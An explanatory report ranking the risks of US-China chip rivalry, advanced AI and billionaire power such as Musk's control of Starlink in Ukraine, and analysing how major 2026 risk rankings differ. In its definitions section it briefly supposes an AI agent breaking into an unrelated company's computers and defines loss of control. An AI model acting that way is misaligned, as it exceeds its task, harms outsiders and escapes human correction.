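# Ranking the risks of chip competition with China, advanced AI and concentrated private power

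## The three threats and the terms used to compare them

Governments, insurers and research bodies rank dangers to decide where to put money and attention. Three dangers are now widely debated: the contest between the United States and China over semiconductors (the chips that do the computing in phones, weapons and data centres), increasingly capable artificial intelligence, and the power of a few very rich people over infrastructure and politics. Analysts disagree about which is the greatest. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how likely a war over Taiwan is. The rest arises because the three are different kinds of thing: a rivalry between states, a technology and a distribution of power.

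Chip competition with China is a rivalry, advanced AI is a technology, and concentrated private power is a way of distributing power. A rivalry can run for decades without hurting many people. A technology does damage through particular uses and failures, and a distribution of power does damage through decisions that the people who hold it may never make. Ranking the three therefore requires specifying which harm is meant, to whom, and by when.

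### Where each threat begins and ends

Chip competition is the rivalry between the United States and China over designing, making and obtaining advanced semiconductors. It includes the risk of conflict over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. In an interview with the economics blog Noahpinion, *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, Miller separated two American worries: that China could disrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan, and that it could catch up technologically. Beijing sees a different danger, because the US uses export controls (limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad) to hold China's industry back.

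A Chinese blockade of Taiwan clearly meets this definition, but a tariff dispute over soybeans or cars between the same two governments does not, even if it costs billions, because it doesn't affect who can make or buy advanced chips. China's 2023 decision to bar many of its companies from buying memory chips from the American firm Micron is one borderline case, because the dispute was about access to chips but the damage was commercial.

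Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their expected successors. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a review of 26 slow-moving dangers, defines "frontier AI" in nearly the same way. It lists among the dangers progress that outpaces safety measures, deliberate misuse, and disruption to society and the economy. If an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, broke into the computers of a company unrelated to its task, that would count as a threat from advanced AI, because the harm comes from the system's capability and could spread faster than people respond. A chatbot giving the wrong year for a treaty would not count, because a reader can look the year up and the damage stops there. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. The break-in would not meet that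 definition if engineers could shut the agent down and repair what it did, even if the damage was serious.

Concentrated private power means that a few individuals, or the firms they run, control wealth, infrastructure and political decisions with weak outside checks. The standard example is Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The Ukrainian army depends on it for communications. A 2025 Reuters investigation, carried by Arise News, reported that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022. Staff switched off at least 100 terminals, and a Ukrainian official said that the encirclement of a Russian position failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without naming an error. If Reuters' sources are right, Musk changed the course of a battle in a war he was not a party to, without any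 court or parliament having a say.

A second episode is harder to classify. *Starlink* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that in mid-October 2026 Ukrainian crews lost contact with drones they steered through Starlink's military package. Someone had, without warning, stopped the terminals from working above 160 kilometres an hour. Units lost drones worth millions of dollars before the limit was lifted a week later. *Musk's meddling in Ukraine's Starlink is a warning to every country* (Alpert, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Musk gave the order personally. Musk says that the US military and ultimately the president set such limits, according to a Deutsche Welle article carried by the Moldovan paper Ziarul de Gardă under the title *Starlink*. The article left open who had decided. If Musk's account is right, this was a government acting through a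 contractor, which is a different problem from concentrated private power.

Wealth alone does not meet the definition. Somebody with ten billion dollars in index funds cannot shut off anything that an army, a hospital or an electorate depends on. A dominant company does not automatically meet it either. Two firms held between 70 and 90 per cent of the UK cloud computing market in 2023, according to the UK government, but a competition regulator has been investigating that market. Whether the firms meet the definition depends on how effective such a check is.

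### How chipmakers build an advanced chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds, in the most advanced cases, billions of microscopic switches called transistors. Smaller transistors let a chip do more calculations with the same amount of electricity. Engineers at firms such as Nvidia or Apple first lay out the circuit with specialised software. Most design firms don't own a factory, so they send the finished pattern to a fabrication plant, or "fab". There, machines coat a silicon disc with a light-sensitive film, a lithography machine projects the pattern onto it, and other machines etch material away or deposit new material. The fab repeats these steps layer by layer until the circuit is complete. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that produce it.

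Those machines explain much about the form the rivalry takes. Miller told Noahpinion in 2023 that ASML had needed three decades to develop them, that makers produce only dozens of the advanced tools a year, and that each one takes several aircraft to transport and needs ASML staff on site to run. He therefore thought smuggling one was nearly impossible, and he considered copying one very hard. He stressed reliability as the main difficulty. A machine has hundreds of thousands of components, and if 100,000 of them each failed once a year, something would break about every five minutes. His remarks are three years old, so they are weak evidence of how far Chinese engineers have got since.

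Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. On William Blair's *Are Microchips the New Oil*, an investment firm's podcast, Miller put its share at 90 per cent and compared this with Saudi Arabia's 10 to 15 per cent of the world's oil. But in *Chris Miller on the Politics of Semiconductors in U.S.-China Competition*, he told the Asia Experts Forum that American, Japanese, Korean, Taiwanese and European firms each hold part of the supply chain, and that he expected this to last, probably forever. At Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, he said that no single country can make even a moderately advanced chip by itself. Each side can therefore hurt the other by withholding its part of the chain, and a war in one place can stop chip production in many others.

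AI developers need these chips in bulk. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text or other data. Every adjustment takes a huge number of multiplications, and because most of them can run at the same time, developers spread the work over many thousands of connected chips in data centres. Weaker chips do the same calculations more slowly and use more electricity. The UK government estimates that the computation used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which would mean it grows eight to sixteen times a year. The estimate comes from a 2023 review, so it is only a rough guide to the pace in 2026. A state that can withhold chips can slow another state's AI development, and whoever owns the data centres has a large say in who trains the biggest models.

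### Events and conditions, threats and risks

The threats compared here include events with a clear start, such as a blockade, and gradual changes, such as the loss of a technological lead or a government's growing dependence on one supplier. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which is based on a yearly survey of experts, covers both by defining a global risk as the possibility of an "event or condition" that would harm a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. The Forum distinguishes these risks from structural forces, which are long-term shifts that alter the speed and spread of risks, and it counts geostrategic shifts and technological acceleration among them. Under that scheme, the rivalry between Washington and Beijing and the general advance of AI are largely background, and the risks are their possible results, such as an armed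 conflict.

British officials cover acute and chronic risks in two separate documents. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines acute risks as discrete events that call for an emergency response, and chronic risks as continuous challenges that erode the economy, security or way of life over years. Officials score only acute risks for likelihood and impact, because they found that probabilistic methods work less well on systemic, enduring problems. The chronic list includes AI, the dominance of global technology companies, threats from hostile states and reliance on global supply chains. Parts of these risks also appear in the register as events, such as a cyber attack.

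Events and conditions need different measures because a probability applies to an event within a period. For a condition that already exists, how bad it is and how fast it is getting worse are more informative than a probability. Each of the three threats comes in both forms, so a list that sets "blockade of Taiwan" beside "concentration of power" compares a probability with a trend. An analyst can restate a condition as an event, such as "by 2030 the owner of one network decides the outcome of a war", and estimate its probability, but that estimate leaves out the harm that builds up without any such event.

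Security analysts also keep "threat" and "risk" apart. DHS (2010), the US Department of Homeland Security, uses "threat" in its risk lexicon for any occurrence, person, entity or action with the potential to do harm. When the harm is deliberate, its analysts estimate the threat as the likelihood that an adversary attempts an attack, given the adversary's intent and capability. Risk is wider: the potential for an unwanted outcome, as its likelihood and consequences determine it. In the simplest version the pieces multiply:

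risk = (probability of an attempt) × (probability that the attempt succeeds) × (harm if it succeeds)

To use invented numbers, if there is a 10 per cent chance of an attempt within five years and an even chance that it would succeed, the chance of the harm is 5 per cent. The risk from a frightening adversary can therefore be small if the defences are good. A hazard can also pose a large risk without any adversary. DHS cautions that the probability used in this multiplication may depend on the consequences when human choice is involved, because attackers can pick targets for the damage an attack would do. For example, the leverage Beijing would gain from a blockade would depend partly on how much the rest of the world needs Taiwan's chips.

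The strict sense of "threat" fits chip competition best, because a government can have both the intent and the means to blockade an island. It fits AI misuse fairly well, with the misuser as the adversary. It fits loss of control poorly, because the harm can occur without a hostile person and it is disputed whether an AI system can have intent in the relevant sense. It is therefore safer to ask how likely that hazard is to appear at all. Owners of concentrated private power clearly have the capability, but their intent is often unknown or changes with their mood or business interests. "Threat" is still the usual word for all three, in DHS's broad sense.

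### The criteria behind a ranking

Published rankings and the arguments around them draw on six criteria, though few use all of them.

- Likelihood: the probability that a stated harm occurs within a stated period.
- Severity: how bad the harm is if it occurs, counted in lives, in economic output or in loss of self-government.
- Imminence: how soon the harm could begin.
- Irreversibility: how far the harm resists repair once it has happened.
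- Controllability: how far people can stop or limit the harm once it has begun.
- Preparedness: how ready institutions are now to prevent the harm or respond to it.

Comparisons of risk depend mostly on the first two terms, likelihood and impact. The British register plots only these, and it sorts likelihood into five bands, from under 0.2 per cent to over 25 per cent. The second-highest band runs from 5 to 25 per cent, so one risk can be nearly five times as likely as another and still get the same likelihood score.

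The other criteria can give different ratings for the same event, as the Starlink cap of October 2026 shows. Controllability was low for the Ukrainians, who could not lift the cap themselves. The interruption was reversible, since service came back within a week, but the drone losses were permanent. Preparedness was mixed. According to a summary of a report in *The Atlantic* on the Ukrainian site Головне в Україні, a volunteer group had warned military units on 11 October to keep every alternative system ready, but no other network could quickly replace Starlink at the same scale.

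Adding up all six scores would be a mistake because they overlap. Good preparation makes some harms less likely and others less severe, so adding a separate score for preparedness may count the same advantage two or three times.

### Lives, output and self-government

People who rank these threats often measure severity in different units without saying so. A war over Taiwan would kill people, but the familiar warning about its chips is about lost output. In his interview with Chau (2023), *The World Would be Plunged into a Manufacturing Crisis Unseen Since 1929*, Miller compared the loss with the Great Depression. Those who fear loss of control over AI tend to count lives. Critics of concentrated private power mostly worry about self-government, meaning people's ability to choose and remove those who make binding decisions over them. The harm to self-government can be serious even if nobody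 dies and the economy grows.

Lives and economic output can be partly compared using what economists call the value of a statistical life. They derive it mostly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, or from surveys of what people would pay for a little more safety. The IADC Lexicon, under *Value of Statistical Life*, reprints a DHS example in which a measure expected to save 20 lives is worth $100 million, at $5 million a life. The method suits small changes in risk spread over many people. It doesn't give a meaningful figure for the death of everyone alive, which it would value at about $40,000 trillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year.

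Even within its proper range, the dollar value placed on a life can change which disaster ranks as worse. If one disaster costs $1 trillion and kills nobody, and another kills 100,000 people and costs nothing else, the first is twice as bad at $5 million a life, but the second is worse at $12 million. A third disaster, in which a country of 50 million people loses the power to vote out its government, can't be ranked against these two until someone puts a price on self-government, and no comparable market or official rate supplies one.

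Institutions compare different kinds of harm by scoring them. The World Economic Forum asks respondents to rate severity from 1 to 7, considering populations, the economy and environmental resources. The list omits self-government, so respondents who worry about oligarchs have to decide for themselves how to express that harm in the Forum's terms. British officials assess seven kinds of impact, including security and international order, and the 2026 register has a new entry on threats to democracy. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) scored each kind from 0 to 5 and combined the scores into one. Any such formula depends on its writers' choice of how much each kind of harm counts relative to the others. The Forum's scores can't be compared with the British ones because, as DHS puts it, scores of this type have no meaning outside the method that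 produced them.

### Three horizons

Counting from autumn 2026, the short term runs for two years, to late 2028. The medium term runs from then until late 2036, ten years from the start, and the long term is everything after that. The World Economic Forum uses almost the same dates, 2028 and 2036, in its survey, but it asks about severity over two years and over ten, so its longer period includes the shorter one. Its survey does not cover the long term as defined here.

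A horizon marks when a harm starts, which can be long before it peaks. An election law rewritten next year to suit one donor would be a short-term event, though most of its damage would come in the long term. The probability of a harm also depends on the length of the period. British officials assess malicious risks such as cyber attacks over two years, because attackers change their plans quickly, and all other risks over five. If the yearly rate held steady, a 5 per cent chance over two years would come to about 12 per cent over five. If an attack and an accident both score 5 per cent, the attack is therefore about two and a half times as likely in any one year.

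## What published risk rankings say

Five organisations published assessments of 2026's risks that cover both AI and US-China rivalry: the World Economic Forum, the consultancy Eurasia Group, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Stimson Center in Washington, and the US intelligence agencies. Their results differ widely. The Tsinghua researchers rank tension in the Taiwan Strait first, while Eurasia Group's analysts think people worry too much about US-China conflict. AI ranks 30th or 5th in the Forum's survey, depending on the period. None of the five lists concentrated private power as a separate risk.

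### The World Economic Forum's survey

The largest of these exercises is the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. The Forum received 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025, and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates and responses that took less than two minutes. Of these, 38 per cent came from people in business, 24 per cent from academia and 10 per cent from government. More than half of the respondents lived in Europe or North America, and only 6 per cent in East Asia. The results therefore mostly reflect the views of Western professionals, which limits their use in assessing the risks of rivalry with China.

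The Forum asked respondents about the same 33 risks in two ways. For 2026, each respondent picked the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale", and the Forum counted the votes. For the periods to 2028 and to 2036, respondents rated the "likely impact (severity)" of the risks from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the ratings. The 2026 column therefore ranks risks by likelihood, and the other two rank them by severity. A risk may change place between 2026 and 2028 only because the question changed.

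Geoeconomic confrontation, the Forum's term for states using tariffs, sanctions and trade controls against each other, came first for 2026 with 18 per cent of the votes, or about 234 people. Armed conflict followed with 14 per cent. AI was eighth with 4 per cent, and inequality tenth with 3 per cent. The vote recorded only first choices, so AI would have received no votes if every respondent had thought it the second most likely cause of a crisis. The exact order of the lower risks means little because those ranked 11th to 17th each drew about 2 per cent.

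Geoeconomic confrontation also came first for severity over two years, with inequality 7th and AI 30th. Over ten years, AI climbed to 5th, the largest rise of any risk, and inequality stayed 7th. Geoeconomic confrontation dropped to 19th, both because others overtook it and because its own score went down. It was the only one of the 33 risks whose severity respondents expected to improve. Small changes in rank between the two-year and ten-year lists mean little, because the average scores in the Forum's chart span only about three points of the scale and neighbouring risks are about a tenth of a point apart on average. AI's rise of 25 places is too large to dismiss for that reason.

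AI can rank 8th for 2026 but 30th for the two years that include it because a small group can believe that AI is the most likely source of a crisis while the average respondent expects it to do little damage. The World Economic Forum gives two possible reasons for the low two-year rank. Respondents may see harm from AI as "still relatively distant", which would mean they expect it to be fairly harmless until 2028. Or they may count the harm under more current risks, such as armed conflict or disinformation, in which case they may think AI is already doing serious harm. Disinformation ranked 2nd, and cyber insecurity, which could also include harm from AI, ranked 6th. The ranks alone don't show which explanation is right.

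The phrase "likely impact" is also ambiguous. Suppose a respondent believes that an AI disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening by 2028 and would be as bad as the scale allows. She could enter a 7, for the harm if it happens, or a 1, for the harm she expects after allowing for the odds. The Forum's definition of severity allows either answer. This hardly affects the score for tariffs, which governments are already imposing, but it could move loss of control over AI from one end of the list to the other.

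AI ranked much higher in a separate Forum poll. Between March and June 2025, over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five risks most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country over the next two years. AI was the most common choice in Germany, the second in Ghana and the third in Indonesia. The survey that placed AI 30th also looked two years ahead, but it asked experts about the whole world, and at a different time, so the wording can't account for the whole difference.

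The entry nearest to concentrated private power is "concentration of strategic resources and technologies". The Forum defines it as a situation in which a few individuals, businesses or states hold important minerals, materials or technologies and can control access to them and their prices. It ranked 12th for 2026, 15th over two years and 11th over ten. The definition would cover SpaceX's control of Starlink, but also China's hold over critical minerals. Because it is limited to control of access and prices, it would exclude a billionaire who used a media company to decide who governs. Inequality ranks higher, but it concerns wealth, which alone is not concentrated private power.

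### Eurasia Group's list for investors

Eurasia Group sells political analysis to companies and investors. Its president, Ian Bremmer, and its chairman, Cliff Kupchan, write its yearly list of ten risks. According to the news site AlterNet, Bremmer said in a video that they rank the risks by impact, likelihood and imminence. Eurasia Group (2026) gives no scores in its summary of the list, so a reader can't tell whether a risk ranks low because it is unlikely, mild or far off.

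Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) ranked President Trump's attempt to dismantle the checks on his own power as the top risk for 2026. They wrote that imminent conflict between the two biggest powers, the United States and China, "isn't even a top risk", and listed it under "red herrings", their label for issues that get a lot of attention but are unlikely to cause much instability in the year ahead.

Bremmer and Kupchan's second-highest risk of the year, "Overpowered", is nevertheless about technological rivalry with China, though they don't expect that rivalry to lead to a clash. They see the risk in electricity rather than chips, arguing that China has mastered batteries, electric vehicles, drones and the electricity supply behind them, while the United States is giving up this field. They think the US may build the best AI models and still lose the market if China can power and deploy AI on a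 larger scale.

AI itself comes 8th, under the heading "AI eats its users". Bremmer and Kupchan argue that AI can't yet meet investors' expectations, so some leading companies will exploit their users to justify their valuations, as social media companies did, but with more influence over what people think. They worry that people will think and socialise less, and say outright that superhuman machines are not the near-term threat. Their concern is close to a worry about private power, since the harm comes from a few companies whose business decisions nobody effectively checks.

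Their sixth risk, "state capitalism with American characteristics", is nearly the reverse. Trump favours businesses that align with him and puts others at a disadvantage. The owner of a favoured company may make a lot of money and still depend on the president's goodwill. Both this risk and the first are about concentrated power, but an elected official holds most of it.

A year earlier, Bremmer and Kupchan had ranked a breakdown in relations between the US and China third. They expected an unmanaged separation of the two economies, with technology policy as the main point of conflict. *Top risks of 2025, reviewed*, published by Eurasia Group's own media company, GZERO Media, judged this the least accurate of the ten predictions. The two governments began 2025 with an alarming trade confrontation. Then China restricted exports of critical minerals, Trump recognised that the danger to the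 American economy was real, and both sides began to manage the dispute. In a video for GZERO Media, Bremmer said that relations had broken down sharply but far more briefly than he had expected. He had correctly predicted a crisis but misjudged how it would develop, because he underestimated how much each side could hurt the other.

The 2025 list also ranked AI 8th, under the title "AI Unbound". The prediction was that most governments would regulate lightly and that safeguards would fall behind the technology. GZERO's writers found this the hardest risk to evaluate, because so much AI development happens out of view, and suggested that the forecast was perhaps a bit early. They point out that China got the Trump administration to allow chip exports, and that the Communist Party can manage any disruption AI causes to its politics. These reasons are weak, because neither is evidence of whether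 safeguards kept up.

Other predictions did better. The company's review rated the sixth, about Iran, among the most accurate because Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war that year. The fourth, about Trump's economic policy, included a stronger dollar, but the dollar fell. Nobody can calculate how good the forecasters were without a probability for each prediction, and a company reviewing its own product has a reason to be generous. Even so, the review gives no sign that higher-ranked predictions were more reliable.

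The rivalry then moved in opposite directions on the two most prominent lists. Bremmer and Kupchan moved US–China conflict from third place to the red herrings, while the Forum's respondents moved geoeconomic confrontation from ninth to first in the two-year ranking. Timing probably explains part of the difference. The Forum closed its survey on 22 September 2025, after months of arguments over trade. Bremmer and Kupchan wrote after Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had met in South Korea on 30 October and tensions had eased.

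The red-herring judgement has held up so far, and Trump received Xi at the White House in September 2026. But one year without a war is weak evidence, because even if a war had a 5 per cent chance of breaking out each year, 19 years out of 20 would pass without one.

### Tsinghua University's list of dangers to China

Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) ranked only the external dangers to China in 2026. They surveyed and interviewed "dozens" of senior experts and ordered ten risks by probability, potential severity, controllability and how strongly each risk connects with others. They published no scores and didn't say how much each criterion counts. None of the other rankings lists controllability as a criterion.

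The report's table ranks tension in the Taiwan Strait first, worsening relations with Japan second, a deep separation of Chinese and American technology and supply chains third, and AI-enabled cyberattacks eighth. The chapters group the risks by theme, so the separation of technology and supply chains is number six there and AI-enabled cyberattacks are number nine.

The researchers attribute the danger around Taiwan to the Taiwanese authorities' steps towards independence, American arms sales and official contacts, and Japan's growing involvement. They also name moments when the danger could peak, such as the anniversary of the Taiwanese president's inauguration on 20 May and the American midterm elections. Their top-ranked risk is sustained tension involving several countries. They don't claim that an invasion or a blockade is likely in 2026, so their ranking and Eurasia Group's "red herring"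 label can both be correct.

They fear stricter American bans on advanced processors and parts for lithography machines, which would widen the gap between the two countries. Unusually, they also fear "controlled dependency", their term for a strategy of keeping China's AI industry reliant on American technology to delay Chinese substitutes. On this view, China may lose even if Washington sells it chips, so an American government would find it hard to reassure China through export policy alone.

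On AI, the researchers describe automated ransomware, attackers with little skill using powerful tools, and coordinated strikes on power grids or securities trading. They add that victims often can't identify the attacker, which raises the risk of retaliation against the wrong party. They also write that AI systems may approach the ability to improve themselves within the year, but they mention this only as background to cyberattacks and don't discuss what else such systems might do. A separate entry, the fifth, covers financial turmoil and includes a partial collapse of the AI investment bubble. The researchers mention private companies only briefly, as holders of user data that might reveal what officials in sensitive institutions are working on.

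An appendix on bias reviews how "mainstream judgements" of the previous year turned out. For instance, many people had expected American tariffs to devastate Chinese exports, but the researchers put the direct effect at around 5 to 6 per cent. They also report that oil peaked at $85 a barrel during the fighting between Israel and Iran, despite fears that it would pass $100. These were errors of general opinion. The appendix doesn't evaluate an earlier CISS ranking or discuss any past misjudgement about Taiwan or AI, so it offers no evidence on whether Taiwan deserves first place.

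### The Stimson Center and the US intelligence agencies

The Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks* draws on its writers' experience as forecasters at the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US government. It gives each risk a probability rating and claims medium to high confidence in all the ratings. It doesn't say that the list runs from most to least dangerous, so the positions of AI (ninth) and the Asia-Pacific (tenth) may not be ranks.

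They deliberately left China and Taiwan out of the top risks. After the Trump–Xi summit, they expected U.S.–China relations to be steady at least through 2026, and they thought Chinese military pressure on Taiwan was unlikely to go beyond "gray zone" activity, meaning coercion short of open fighting. Their entry on Asia is mostly about tariffs and tension between India and Pakistan.

The section on AI starts with job losses, but the writers suspect that the "real problem" may be AI that achieves much less than its developers promise. Investors have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and a disappointment could set off a crash like the one that followed the dot-com boom. The possibility that AI might wipe out humanity gets one sentence at the end. A single probability can't sensibly cover all these harms, because evidence that one is likely can be evidence that another is not. A crash,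 for example, would cut the money available for more capable systems and might postpone the dangers that come with them.

The conflict with Iran soon tested these lists. The Stimson list had described renewed American or Israeli bombing as "a looming prospect". Eurasia Group's ten risks for 2026 included nothing on a war in the Middle East, and CISS mentioned instability of the Iranian regime only among the unlikely shocks. By 18 March 2026 the United States was in active conflict with Iran, according to its Director of National Intelligence (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). The Forum's respondents had ranked armed conflict second for 2026, but their category included every war, coup and terrorist attack in the world, so it was almost certain to occur.

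Gabbard was presenting the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment. According to her office, it covers the most direct and serious threats to the United States, mainly over the next year (ODNI, 2026). *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* describes three broad parts: the homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors" (Wang, 2026).

Gabbard told senators that the order follows the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, which is why migration and drug cartels come before AI, and AI before Taiwan. It doesn't rank threats by danger and would stay the same if the agencies doubled their estimate of the chance of war, so it is weak evidence of what they fear most. The order can still be defended on the evidence of present harm, since fentanyl still contributes to tens of thousands of American deaths a year and a war over Taiwan hasn't happened.

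Gabbard's comments on each threat are more useful. She called China the most capable competitor in AI, warned about the use of AI in weapons and targeting, and said humans must stay in control of machines that might act against American interests by themselves. The last warning is closer to loss of control than anything in Eurasia Group's summary or the CISS report. On Taiwan, she said China is building the ability to seize the island but probably prefers to create conditions for unification without war.

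Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the agencies' assessment omits disinformation, which the Forum's respondents ranked second over a two-year horizon. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment understates both cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan.

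### Why the lists disagree

| Ranking | Chip competition | Advanced AI | Nearest entry to concentrated private power |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, likeliest crisis of 2026 | Geoeconomic confrontation: 1st | 8th | Concentration of strategic resources and technologies: 12th |
| World Economic Forum, severity over two years | Geoeconomic confrontation: 1st | 30th | Same entry: 15th |
| World Economic Forum, severity over ten years | Geoeconomic confrontation: 19th | 5th | Same entry: 11th |
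| Eurasia Group, 2026 | US–China conflict: unranked, a "red herring" | "AI eats its users": 8th | None; state capitalism is 6th |
| CISS, dangers to China in 2026 | Taiwan Strait: 1st; technology decoupling: 3rd | AI-enabled cyberattacks: 8th | None |
| Stimson Center, 2026 | China and Taiwan left out of the top risks | Listed 9th | None |
| Gabbard, dangers to the US over the next year | Discussed, no rank | Discussed, no rank | None |

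Much of the disagreement comes from whose risk each organisation measures, so the rankings would differ even if the organisations agreed on the facts. The Forum asked about the whole world, CISS about China and the American agencies about the United States, while Eurasia Group writes for investors. An American ban on selling advanced processors is a danger to China, a defensive measure to the United States, and possibly just a change in share prices to an investor who owns shares in several chipmakers.

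Lists with a national viewpoint also tend to leave out the actions of the author's own government. The CISS list explains the danger around Taiwan through what Taipei, Washington and Tokyo do, and barely mentions Chinese military exercises. Gabbard described China's growing forces and presented American policy as the response. A crisis over Taiwan would probably result from each side reacting to the other, and each of these accounts covers only part of that exchange. Analysts outside government are freer to include their own government's actions. The lists from Eurasia Group and Stimson, both based in the United States, open with damage expected from the American president.

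The Forum's data also contain no rank for chip competition as such, because the list splits it across broader entries. Under the Forum's definitions, a ban on chip sales belongs to geoeconomic confrontation, a war over Taiwan to armed conflict and a sudden chip shortage to supply chain disruption. These three entries ranked 1st, 5th and 19th over two years, and 19th, 12th and 26th over ten. Each also covers much that is unrelated to chips, such as steel tariffs or the war in Ukraine. In *These are the top 10 risks in 2026*, Mark Elsner, who runs the Forum's risk work, warns that geoeconomic confrontation could grow into a full economic war with port blockades. A respondent thinking of that would have something close to the Taiwan scenario in mind, while another might be thinking of car tariffs. The first place for geoeconomic confrontation therefore can't be used as a rank for chip competition.

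Splitting a threat across several entries usually pushes it down the list. In the vote for 2026, AI got 4 per cent, disinformation 7 and cyber insecurity 3. If nobody had changed their vote, a single entry combining all three would have had about 14 per cent, level with armed conflict in second place. That is an upper limit on AI's share, because people spread lies and broke into computers before they had AI. Even so, the Forum's choice of categories could have moved AI by up to six places.

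Rankings can also appear to agree when they cover different risks. Eurasia Group and CISS both rank AI eighth, and the Stimson writers rank it ninth, but this isn't a shared judgment that AI is a moderate danger. Eurasia Group was ranking exploitative business models, CISS was ranking cyberattacks, and the Stimson writers were mainly concerned with jobs and a stock market crash. None of them estimated the likelihood of losing control over AI systems, so we can't infer from these rankings where they would place that risk.

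The reasons private power is missing are harder to establish. Most of these lists cover events that could affect states within a year, while an owner's power builds up slowly, often without a single event that can be dated. Intelligence agencies that look mainly for foreign adversaries and criminals have little reason to write about a legal American business. The Forum let respondents name risks they thought were missing, but its published ranks cover only the original 33.

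There is little evidence that a conflict of interest affected these rankings, although business people were the largest group in the Forum's survey and Eurasia Group's clients are companies and investors. Survey respondents who worked for governments ranked the concentration of strategic resources and technologies tenth over ten years, only one place higher than the whole sample did. If business people had been lowering its rank, the gap would probably be larger.

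A risk that is missing from a ranking was not necessarily judged minor. The Forum's respondents considered the risk that a few owners or states might control access to vital technology, and ranked it just outside the top ten for the next decade. The other organisations may have judged private power a minor risk or never considered it, and their rankings don't show which.

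## How likely and how damaging a clash over chips would be

People use "chip war" for three different harms. One is a war or blockade that stops Taiwan's chip output. Another is economic coercion, in which Washington and Beijing withhold chips and minerals from each other. The last is one side gaining a lead in AI or weapons that the other can't close. Economic coercion is already happening. A war over Taiwan would do far more damage but is much less likely in any given year, and a lasting lead would be hard to recognise until long after it had formed.

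### From a blockade to a chip shortage

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips and earns over 60 per cent of the world's revenue from making chips for other companies, according to Centrum.cz's *Washington už nevěří na invazi na Tchaj-wan v roce 2027* (October 2026, in Czech). China could cut off this supply without landing troops, by sending coastguard ships to stop and inspect vessels bound for the island. US Senator Tammy Duckworth thinks Beijing could present such a blockade as a maritime safety measure, according to Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026).

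Insurers would then raise their prices or refuse cover, and many shipping companies would stay away even if nobody fired a shot. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran 26 blockade war games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, for *Lights Out?* (2025). They found that energy was Taiwan's weakest point and that its natural gas would run out after about ten days. Power cuts would stop the fabs and ruin many of the silicon discs being processed. A fab with its own generators would still run out of imported chemicals and spare parts, and it couldn't ship its chips.

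At first, customers abroad would use up their stocks of chips. Then makers of phones, cars and servers would have to halt production because they lacked a few parts, and their other suppliers would lose orders too. New fabs take years to build. An invasion would cause the same shortage faster. It would also kill people, destroy factories and, if the United States intervened, end most trade between the world's two largest economies.

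### How likely an attack on Taiwan is

The latest American judgement is that China is unlikely to invade Taiwan before 2028. The Jerusalem Post's *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say* adds that Beijing "may increasingly look to use force in 2028 and beyond" if the Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth consecutive term. Beijing accuses the party, which governs Taiwan, of seeking independence. Reuters reported this judgement, citing two serving US officials, a former one and another person who knows the American assessments. As Centrum.cz notes, US intelligence agencies also found in their public assessment of March 2026 that China's leaders don't currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification.

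Part of the reason may be temporary, because Xi's purges have left only two working members on the seven-seat Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. A depleted command would struggle to plan and lead a landing across the strait, but Xi can appoint new commanders, and the sources don't include an estimate of how long the rebuilding would take. Taiwan's defence ministry said in June 2026 that it would have less and less warning of an attack.

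"Before 2028" also covers only a little over half of the short term, which runs to late 2028. The remaining months include Taiwan's presidential election and Beijing's reaction to it. The reassuring part of the judgement therefore does not cover the period that the same officials consider more dangerous.

"Unlikely" is also hard to turn into a number. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets out the scale US intelligence agencies use for formal judgements, defines the word as a probability of 20 to 45 per cent. Officials talking to a reporter may have meant 2 per cent. A Taiwan war would rank very differently under these two readings.

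The year 2027 became prominent because William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that China's army was supposed to be able to invade Taiwan by then. He was describing a deadline for readiness, not a planned invasion date. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) argues that many observers overstate the likelihood of war and that the talk of 2027 causes needless panic. The criticism of the date is fair, but it doesn't mean the risk will be lower after 2027.

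Duckworth considers a blockade in 2028 more likely than a full-scale invasion. This is plausible because a blockade needs fewer troops and Beijing could call it off. However, her comparison doesn't include probabilities, and both events could be unlikely.

Expert surveys about longer periods sound more alarming. When the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, polled more than 350 experts for *Welcome to 2035* (2025), 65 per cent agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That figure is the share of experts who agreed, and their average estimate of the chance could be much lower. If two thirds of them thought the chance was 55 per cent and the rest thought it was 10 per cent, the survey would have produced about the same result, but the average estimate would have been only 40 per cent. The experts also answered before Xi had removed most of the military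 commission.

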